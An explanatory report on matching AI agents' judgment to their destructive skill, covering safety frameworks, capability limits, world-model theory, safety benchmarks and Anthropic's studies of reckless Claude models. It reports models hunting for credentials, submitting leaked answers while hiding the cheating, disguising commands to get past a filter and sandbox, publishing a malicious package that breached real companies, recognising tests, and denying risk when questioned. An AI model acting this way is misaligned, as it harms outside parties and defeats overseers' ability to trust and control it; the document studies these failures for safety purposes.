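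Yet the same document contains a strong argument for matching judgment to skill. Anthropic warned that on the rare occasions when the model misbehaved, its skills could make the results very concerning. Suppose a new agent acts recklessly half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time. The expected damage is then five times as high, even though the agent behaves better, so the new agent needs to meet a higher standard of conduct than the old one did.

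Anthropic did apply a condition closer to judgment earlier. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of the model, to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. One day is a short time to look for rare failures, and Anthropic acknowledges that internal use revealed problems in its safety processes.

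### Holding back a whole model

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to one based on a model's judgment. The company held the model back in September 2026 after alignment tests, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is part of raw capability and staying within one's authority is part of judgment, so OpenAI was in effect objecting that the model's capability had advanced further than its judgment.

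This gate still differed from the one in the proposal. OpenAI withheld everything the model could do, including harmless work such as drafting and analysis. The statement gave no figure for the threshold for release, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a less skilled model with the same habits would have passed. A rule that matched judgment to skill would have to settle the second question. Withholding a model from release also doesn't by itself stop the company's own staff from using it.

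OpenAI has proposed an earlier gate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Astra announcement, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. An early gate helps guard against recklessness because an agent can cause damage during training. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

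OpenAI's later guide, *Managing frontier AI risk*, assigns safeguards to three stages. Researchers contain models in sandboxes during development, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and add protection against misuse at public release. At either of the last two stages, developers could also require that a model's judgment match its destructive skills.

### Limits agreed between laboratories

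OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman therefore proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards.

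Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and developers usually measure it at the end of pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

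Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using pretraining loss. The first is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

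Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise), and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also worries laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

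The third objection is especially awkward for anyone who wants judgment to come first, because a limit on perplexity could hold back prediction while leaving developers free to train agents to get more done. Predicting text is closer to foresight than most reinforcement learning on tasks is, though it is not the same as predicting the effects of an action.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, not on the models' own judgment. A laboratory with excellent monitoring and a reckless model might pass, and monitoring helps only if someone can step in before a delete command runs. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability after training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures fit his main worry, AI improving itself without human oversight, but none shows whether an agent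 gives side effects their proper weight. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a laboratory that didn't comply.

### What the safety frameworks require

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent.

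The ideal framework that Stelling and colleagues describe pairs two thresholds. If a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of control must reach a matching level, or the company pauses development or deployment. A rule on judgment would fit this form easily, with destructive skill as the measure of risk and judgment as the measure of control. The controls they describe are mostly safeguards built around a model, such as security against theft, filters and monitoring. They found that measures against loss of control were especially underdeveloped, and that companies typically offered open research directions instead. They also note that a safety case may argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that outside controls would contain it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. Judgment could enter through the last argument, since it is the only one that depends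 on the model's own conduct.

Companies have revised their frameworks since then. Under the third version of Anthropic's policy, when the company releases a "significantly more capable" model, it must publish a discussion of how the model's capabilities and propensities affect the risk. Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways, so this requirement covers judgment, but it sets no standard the model must meet. Anthropic also states that the policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview.

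OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company responded with more monitoring, alignment research and security. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. Alignment research may well improve judgment, but a promise to do more of it does not set a level of judgment that a model must reach. No published framework appears to require measured judgment to improve with each higher level of destructive skill.

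Such a condition might have some legal force. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague.

### What a judgment-matched rule would need

The rule would need a measure of judgment, a threshold for each level of destructive skill, and a test that the model can't recognise as a test.

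A measure of an agent's judgment would have to count unnecessary stops as well as failures to stop, because otherwise an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. It would also have to record what the agent does, since an agent may describe a danger correctly and then ignore it. Existing tests are weak, but even a rough measure could support a rule if the thresholds left a wide margin for error.

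The thresholds can come from a limit on expected damage. Let *n* be the number of tasks that agents carry out each month, *r* the share of tasks in which they act recklessly, and *d* the average damage each time. If *L* is the most damage people will accept in a month, the condition is:

*r* ≤ *L* / (*n* × *d*)

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a month and people will accept 100 units of damage. A developer also has to show that an agent meets the threshold. If the true rate of reckless acts is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *m* independent tests is (1 − *r*)^*m*, which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3/*r*. The table uses invented damage figures to show how quickly the requirements grow.

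| Damage from one reckless act | Highest acceptable rate | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (one company's files) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 units (a large network) | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10,000 units (many networks at once) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Direct testing is impractical for the last row, at least with realistic tasks that take an agent hours. A developer would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model reaches its decisions, or would have to reduce exposure. If selected partners gave the most skilled agents only 1,000 tasks a month, the acceptable rate would rise to 1 in 100,000 and the number of tests needed would fall to 300,000. Restricted access and better judgment can therefore partly replace each other. Starting with a few partners and widening access as the evidence of good judgment grew would be more practical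 than making a single decision to release or withhold.

This calculation treats many small losses as equal to one enormous loss. People may reasonably want a stricter limit for damage that nobody could repair.

All these figures could be wrong if agents can tell when they are being tested. Suppose an agent acts recklessly in one real task in 1,000, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate will be 1 in 10,000, which just meets the requirement in the first row of the table, but its true rate is ten times higher than that row allows. More tests of the same kind would only make people more confident in the wrong number.

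One remedy is to build tests from real work. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview by resampling, in which the model is given records of actual coding sessions and generates new next steps. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. Neither method can prove that a model never recognises a test, but a developer could require both before counting a result towards a threshold.

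### Defenders, rivals and weak measures

Withholding a hacking skill also takes it away from defenders. Moonshot makes this argument for open release, pointing to teams that maintain old code which rarely gets a security review. Anthropic gave the skill to selected defenders first, which probably protects the most widely used software but does little for a small charity with an ageing database. Anthropic also describes the skills useful for defence and attack as the same ones, which suggests that a developer could not release the ability to find and repair flaws while withholding the ability to write attacks. The loss to defenders grows with every month the skill is withheld, which is a reason to make its release depend on a condition that a model can eventually meet.

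Rivals may not wait for judgment to catch up. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws and outperformed the most capable open-weight hacking model of June 2026. By October, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, was reporting scores above 80 per cent for both K3.1 Pro and an open model from DeepSeek, though on a different test of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If judgment arrived eight months after the skill, as in the invented example, open models would match the skill before a closed developer had finished waiting.

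A few months can still be enough to repair the most important flaws. Partial restraint also works better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. An attacker needs only one capable model, so a single uncooperative developer can defeat a restriction meant to prevent misuse. The number of accidents caused by reckless agents depends on how many agents people use and for what. If developers with half the market withhold the skill, and their customers don't switch, there will be roughly half as many opportunities for an accident. But customers might switch, which is why Altman and Brockman want common limits.

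Open weights create a further problem that restraint by closed developers can't solve. Someone who downloads a skilled and careful model can retrain it to be less careful, so a good result on a test of judgment is weak evidence of how the versions people run will behave. For open models, the only safeguards likely to last are those that keep the skill out of the model before release. By Moonshot's figures, even these have so far removed only a small part of the skill.

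The hardest objection to answer may be that tests measure judgment poorly. A developer under commercial pressure could choose an easy test and use a passing result to justify giving an agent more skill and wider access than it would otherwise have dared. Supporters can reply that developers already make these decisions with less evidence, often without any stated standard, and that even an imperfect test can catch a model as visibly unready as GPT-6.1 Astra. This reply is a good argument for withholding skills from models that fail, but a much weaker one for granting them to models that pass, particularly at the highest levels of destructive skill, where nobody could run enough tests.

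## The case that better foresight is simply more capability

Critics doubt that developers can advance an AI's judgment in isolation, the way they can withhold a hacking skill, because planning consists of predicting consequences. An agent that gets better at foreseeing damage also gets better at foreseeing which actions will finish its task, and so gains raw capability.

### One model for success and harm

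An agent that plans considers several actions, predicts the outcomes of each and takes the one with the highest expected value. In the notation used earlier, its choice is:

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

"Argmax" selects the action with the largest sum. V can include both a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for damage, but both use the same P. An agent clearing disk space must know what a delete command does, which programs use which folders, and which folders take up the most room. All of this helps it free up space, and much of it also helps it avoid breaking something.

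Suppose the agent scores each plan by its chance of success minus *w* times its chance of serious damage, where *w* is the weight on damage:

Score = P(success) − *w* × P(damage)

Plan A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and does serious damage 10 per cent of the time. Plan B succeeds 70 per cent of the time and does serious damage 1 per cent. Choosing B gives up 20 percentage points of success to avoid 9 percentage points of damage, so the agent prefers B only if *w*, the weight it gives to damage relative to success, exceeds 20/9, or about 2.2.

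| Weight on damage | Agent's estimate of A's damage rate | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% (correct) | 0.40 | 0.65 | B |
| 5 | 2% (too low) | 0.80 | 0.65 | A |
| 0 | 10% (correct) | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |

To choose B, the agent needs both a good estimate and enough weight on damage. At a weight of 5, it chooses A whenever its estimate is below 5 per cent.

If an agent gives damage zero weight, better foresight only serves the task and can lead to more damage. Suppose a better model lets the agent discover plan C, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time and does serious damage 30 per cent of the time. An agent that gives damage no weight switches from A to C, and the damage rate triples. An agent that gives damage a weight of 5 scores C at −0.55 and stays with B.

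Even an agent that gives no weight to damage will avoid some of it, since crashing the server would also stop the agent from finishing. It has no such reason to protect the customer records, because losing them doesn't affect the amount of free space.

### What capable agents must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its developers intended it to. Some researchers once hoped to build general agents that react well to each situation without ever learning how the world works, but the proof rules this out under the same assumptions.

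Their proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Fixed probabilities determine what each action does. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to *n* subgoals must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

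The proof extracts the world model by offering the agent choices. An experimenter might set a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways: a certain action leads to a certain state at most three times in ten tries, or it does so more than three times. The agent's next move shows which way it has chosen, and a competent agent will choose the likelier one. The experimenter then changes three to four, five and so on until the choice flips, which reveals roughly how likely the agent's behaviour takes the result to be. Repeating this for every action in every state produces a complete model from behaviour alone. If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the extracted estimate is at most:

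√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. If an agent handles goals of up to 101 subgoals with δ at 0.1, its estimate for a result with a true chance of 50 per cent must be within about 7.5 percentage points of that chance. For a result with a true chance of 2 per cent, such as a serious loss from deleting the backup folder, the estimate must be within about 2.1 points. An estimate of zero would meet that second limit, so the guarantee is almost useless for unlikely results. Richens and colleagues note that agents may not need to learn unlikely transitions at all. Disasters are usually unlikely transitions, so an agent can be very capable and still have poor foresight about them.

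The theorem has other limits. It does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and a second theorem in the paper shows that these agents need no world model. It shows that an agent's behaviour contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan or to check for side effects. It also assumes that the agent's environment is finite, unchanging and fully visible to it, and real companies are none of these. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only some of their surroundings and to less general agents.

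The original result seems fairly robust in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Training in prediction makes agents more capable

The theorem says that capability brings foresight. The objection also needs the reverse, that foresight brings capability, and training experiments support this directly.

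Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, started with records of experts completing tasks such as online shopping and travel planning. At each step, they had a language model try several actions the expert had not taken. They trained the model to predict what followed, including side effects and error messages, and then to imitate the expert. In all eight environments, these models beat models trained on imitation alone by 0.9 to 18.4 points. In a simulated online shop, the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8 to 60.2 per cent. In the three environments where the team then used reinforcement learning, the models trained on prediction ended with higher scores.

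Keeping the predictor separate from the agent doesn't stop better prediction from making the agent more capable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts what an agent will see after each action. It was trained on more than 10 million records of agents using computers. The team used it as a simulator in which a different model practised tasks, and that second model's scores on two agent benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second didn't improve, so most of the gain came from better prediction.

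A developer can also direct prediction towards the task alone. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a training method that uses a separate world model and values each predicted change by its effect on task success. A prediction that the company will lose its customer records would have no value under this method unless the loss interfered with the task.

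### Whether judgment comes by itself

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) says that improving an agent's world model makes it more capable and can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. Planning further ahead helps an agent reach difficult goals, and might also make it more careful about irreversible actions.

Because of this connection, some people expect judgment to arrive with capability, so nobody needs to work on it separately. Others worry that work on judgment will bring dangerous capabilities sooner. These views are in some tension, because if capability reliably brought judgment with it, speeding up both would be less dangerous.

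Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls the optimistic view the "intelligence-completeness thesis". It holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent will consider the long term, other people and irreversible losses, because these affect its ability to achieve any goal. Chang accepts that smarter systems are better at this on average but rejects the thesis, mainly for two reasons. First, pursuing a goal more effectively doesn't lead an agent to question the goal. An agent told to clean up a code repository might make it look tidier by deleting the tests that reveal errors. Second, according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals are logically independent, so a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal.

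Orthogonality shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee judgment, but more intelligent models could still usually have better judgment. For example, developers train models on human writing and human preferences, and a more capable model might learn more from both. Chang admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't sharp, and leaves empirical tests to later work.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. It combined results from twelve ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated this score with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that both scores rank the models in the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely, so a company could "safetywash"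 by presenting an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

Their models, such as Llama 3, are now very old. Newer studies have made similar comparisons with agents:

- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks, and later added more models for some comparisons.
- *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compared eight models that operate phones.
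- *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous abilities when they had the chance.

| What the model has to do | Correlation with capability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about everyday ethics | 0.82 | Ren and colleagues |
| Judge whether a recorded agent run was unsafe | 0.71 | Wang and colleagues |
| Choose a safe action at a risky moment on a phone | 0.24 | *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* |
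| Avoid using dangerous abilities | 0.10 | *PropensityBench* |
| Avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44, or −0.16 with more models | Wang and colleagues |
| Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | Ren and colleagues |

The studies measured capability in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little, but the broad pattern fits the planning formula. More capable models are much better at recognising danger and wrongdoing, which mostly depends on P, but not reliably better at choosing well, which also depends on V. They also know more that is useful for attacks. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between capability and scores on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

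In the phone study, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed nearly the same share of ordinary tasks, 53.0 and 52.8 per cent. But when they reached a risky moment and took a relevant action, Claude's action was safe 88.0 per cent of the time and MobileAgent's only 31.4 per cent.

But eight models are a small sample, and small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks when they used seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. Their negative figure for blackmail and leaks is also uncertain, so it doesn't show that capability makes models worse.

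Tests of newer models give little support to the view that judgment improves automatically with capability. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which put coding agents in control of robot arms, GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72 per cent of cases at low reasoning effort and 94 per cent at high effort. Some of those cases involved malicious instructions, so the result is partly about misuse.

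*LPS-Bench* (2026) is the best evidence for the optimistic view. It tested computer-use agents on long tasks and found that models that followed instructions better also tended to plan more safely, particularly models with private weights. The paper suggests that safety training may be part of the reason. If so, better judgment didn't come from capability alone, because the companies with the most capable models had also worked on judgment.

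Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. After they adjusted for capability, a model's developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks. We would expect this result if training choices made the difference, though it can't prove that they did.

### Whether pushing judgment speeds up danger

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test for safety research that might also advance capability. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety goal and how much it improves general abilities, such as accuracy at classifying images or scores in video games. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the effects on general abilities "capabilities externalities". They want safety research to improve the balance between safety and capability, ideally with almost none of these effects.

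Their own example is anomaly detection, detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate, so safety improves much more than it would have by default.

Work on foresight looks suspicious by this standard. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) fills in the test's checklist for its own proposal. That checklist includes "general prediction" and "planning" among the abilities that safety researchers should try not to advance. A foresight project could still pass if it reduced harm by much more than it raised capability.

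Nobody knows whether the prediction training described above would pass, because Zhang and colleagues measured task success but not harm. The correlations can't answer this either, because they show which abilities tend to occur together in finished models, not how training one ability affects another. Even if two abilities were uncorrelated across models because companies made different choices, training one could still improve the other.

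More direct evidence suggests that developers can improve safe conduct separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict. The two-plan example shows why this is plausible. Raising the weight on damage from 0 to 5 makes the agent switch from plan A to plan B, which reduces its capability by lowering its success rate from 90 to 70 per cent. The worry about spillover is therefore much stronger for foresight than for weighing.

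In the first appendix to *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought gives a different answer, which depends on the application. Some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, are peripheral to AI progress. Work on them might speed up AI progress slightly by adding to the excitement and attracting investment, or slow it slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, and the direct benefits of a well-chosen tool to matter much more.

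Other applications could noticeably speed up AI progress in general. Forethought would compare the benefit of having such an application earlier with the benefit of the extra time people would have to prepare if it weren't pursued. It expects the loss from going without useful applications to grow as AI shapes more of the world.

The gains in task success suggest that training foresight into agents is likely to speed up AI in this way. Forethought offers a way to weigh the downsides of such work but doesn't conclude whether it is worthwhile in general. That depends on how much spillover there is, as in the earlier example of arrival dates.

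### Separating foresight from the task

Even if foresight and planning use the same model, developers may be able to limit how much one helps the other. They could choose what the model learns to predict, who can use its predictions, and whether to use them only to block actions.

Some predictions contribute much more to safety than to the task. For example, learning to predict whether the company will need its customer records should add little to an agent's skill at freeing up disk space. Rare disasters are another promising target, since under the theorem a capable agent can still know almost nothing about them. This approach works less well for predicting what software will do next. When the Qwen team trained a model to predict the results of only typed commands, its predictions also improved for software engineering, web search and other tools.

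Calibration might also be separable from capability. A model is well calibrated if the things it calls 10 per cent likely happen one time in ten. Ren and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.20) between calibration error and accuracy. Better calibration would help an agent that puts plan A's damage rate at 2 per cent when it is really 10 per cent.

But calibration isn't enough. Suppose half of an agent's plans resemble A and half resemble B, and it can't tell which are which. It could give every plan a damage rate of 5.5 per cent, the average of 10 and 1, and be perfectly calibrated. With a weight of 5, it would score A at 0.625 and B at 0.425, and choose A. The agent also has to distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones, and that ability is more likely to depend on general knowledge and reasoning.

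Another approach is to keep predictions away from agents. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to build passive oracles, which answer questions without acting, and to use predictive models to check whether an agent's plans are safe. An oracle built for people adds nothing to an agent's skills as long as the agent can't consult it and nobody uses it for training. The Qwen results show how easily that could change, since the same predictive model was used to train better agents. Only the developer's rules about access maintain the separation. A developer could also put such a simulator to better use by letting agents delete simulated backups thousands of times and penalising them for it.

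The tightest restriction is to let a prediction only veto an action. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest chance of success among those that pass:

maximise P(success) subject to P(damage) ≤ limit

With a limit of 5 per cent, a separate model would block plans A and C, leaving the agent with B. The agent's success rate would fall from 95 per cent with C to 70 per cent with B. A veto gives the agent no new plans, so the immediate spillover is close to zero. It works even if the agent itself puts no weight on damage, but the separate model must estimate damage well.

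An agent that can submit unlimited plans could still learn from which ones are refused. If its developer trains it to avoid refusals, it may learn to predict damage, or it may learn which kinds of damage the vetoing model fails to detect. Restricting a predictor to vetoes also doesn't stop the company that built it from connecting it to an agent's planner whenever the company wants a more capable product. Reliably predicting that a plan will wreck a network requires a great deal of knowledge about networks, which the planner could also use.

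## The case that reckless agents often see the harm and proceed

If agents already foresee much of the damage they do, training them to forecast better would make them more capable and prevent little harm. Most of the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, whose researchers have examined activity inside its models during misconduct. They also replayed incidents in which several models broke into outside systems, altering the evidence to see what would have stopped the models.

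### Signs of awareness inside the model

Anthropic used two main tools to study reckless behaviour in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The first, a sparse autoencoder, separates a network's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to become active for a particular idea, such as risky code. The second, an activation verbaliser, turns the same activity into short English descriptions.

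In April 2026 Anthropic reported that features suggesting some awareness of a violation were often active while the model committed it. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign and told the user so. When the user replied that it had done so before, the model searched for credentials in increasingly intrusive ways. A feature for security risks became active at the first intrusive step and grew stronger as the search continued, alongside features for persisting after failure. Anthropic guesses that the drive to finish outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

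In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote too broad a search, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests a mistake. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer anyway and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion.

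Anthropic reported similar findings for Claude Mythos 5 in June. In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that its next step was to check whether the network was reachable, but its command disguised the address, and the verbaliser's output described a trick to get past the filter. Other cases were visible without special tools, as when the model wrote that it was working around a sandbox and then did so.

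This evidence is limited because an active feature means that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it believes the action is wrong. A feature for risky code could also be active while a model reads a security textbook. In one Mythos Preview session, features for policy violation and secrecy were active as the model worked around a block, yet the verbaliser's output suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Verbalisers can also invent details. And because the researchers mostly examined sessions flagged as suspicious, the results can't show how often reckless acts involve awareness.

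An agent can also know that an action breaks a rule without foreseeing the harm. The disk-space agent might know that it had no permission to delete a folder but not that the folder held the only backup.

Steering experiments provide better evidence because researchers add or subtract a feature's pattern in the model's internal activity and see whether the model's behavior changes. In the credentials case, Anthropic found that strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature greatly reduced the searching, often because the model stopped and called the task unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered the intrusive step and used ordinary methods instead. At the feature's natural strength, the warning was apparently present but too weak to stop the model, so the model seems more likely to have underweighted the risk than to have failed to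 foresee it.

Early versions of Mythos Preview were also less likely to do something destructive when they deliberated in writing first. Steering them towards traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions, while steering them towards feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect.

### Four exercises that reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. Each exercise gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They did say there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, without the usual safeguards against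 hacking.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies checking new packages for threats.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had almost the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. The same mistake occurred in four separate runs.
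- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration prevented this. It then broke into an outside system and read one person's private information, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

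A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the models' internet access to the misconfiguration rather than to a model deciding to break out. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. It tested this explanation on the first three incidents and has studied the fourth much less.

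Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. It has therefore signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR has wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

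### What Mythos 5 did with the evidence

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the result of each action, without the rest of the session, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged that 79 per cent of the results likely came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as real. It attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

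Part of this gap may be reasonable. The original model had instructions saying that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies did not. But a long series of results should eventually overcome even a strong initial belief. Suppose an agent starts out 99 per cent sure that its surroundings are simulated, and each new result is twice as likely to occur on the real internet as in a simulation. If the results are independent, the odds that the internet is real after *n* of them are:

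Odds = (1/99) × 2^*n*

After seven results, the agent should think the internet is more likely real than not, and after ten it should be about 91 per cent sure. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, but it seems to have explained away each sign separately instead of considering them together. For instance, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

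It also became less willing to admit possible harm as it became more committed. The researchers paused the session at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. It answered that they might about 88 per cent of the time shortly after deciding to publish the package, but almost never by the time it published it. It admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent otherwise).

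In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent and added that its immediate next step was harmless in itself. It should have changed its plan even at the lower estimate. If finishing the exercise is worth 1 unit and attacking an outside company does 1,000 units of harm, a 1 per cent chance of attacking one means an expected loss of 10 units. In cases where the model had admitted a possible risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it then denied there was any risk 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time.

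In the most direct test, Anthropic returned to two early points in the session, edited what the model saw so that its surroundings looked more real or more simulated, and let it continue. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, signs of a real system increased how often it said the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 per cent of replays. The share of replays in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent.

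"Might be real" can cover a wide range of beliefs, so although this looks like an agent that sees the harm and proceeds, it may not be. When the researchers asked directly about effects on real people or systems, the model acknowledged them in 17 per cent of replays with the added evidence and 10 per cent without, a difference small enough to be chance. The edits may have changed what the model wrote about its surroundings more than what it expected to happen.

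A final edit stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It therefore gave some weight to real harm, but apparently only once the harm was certain. An agent with good judgment would have stopped at a much lower probability.

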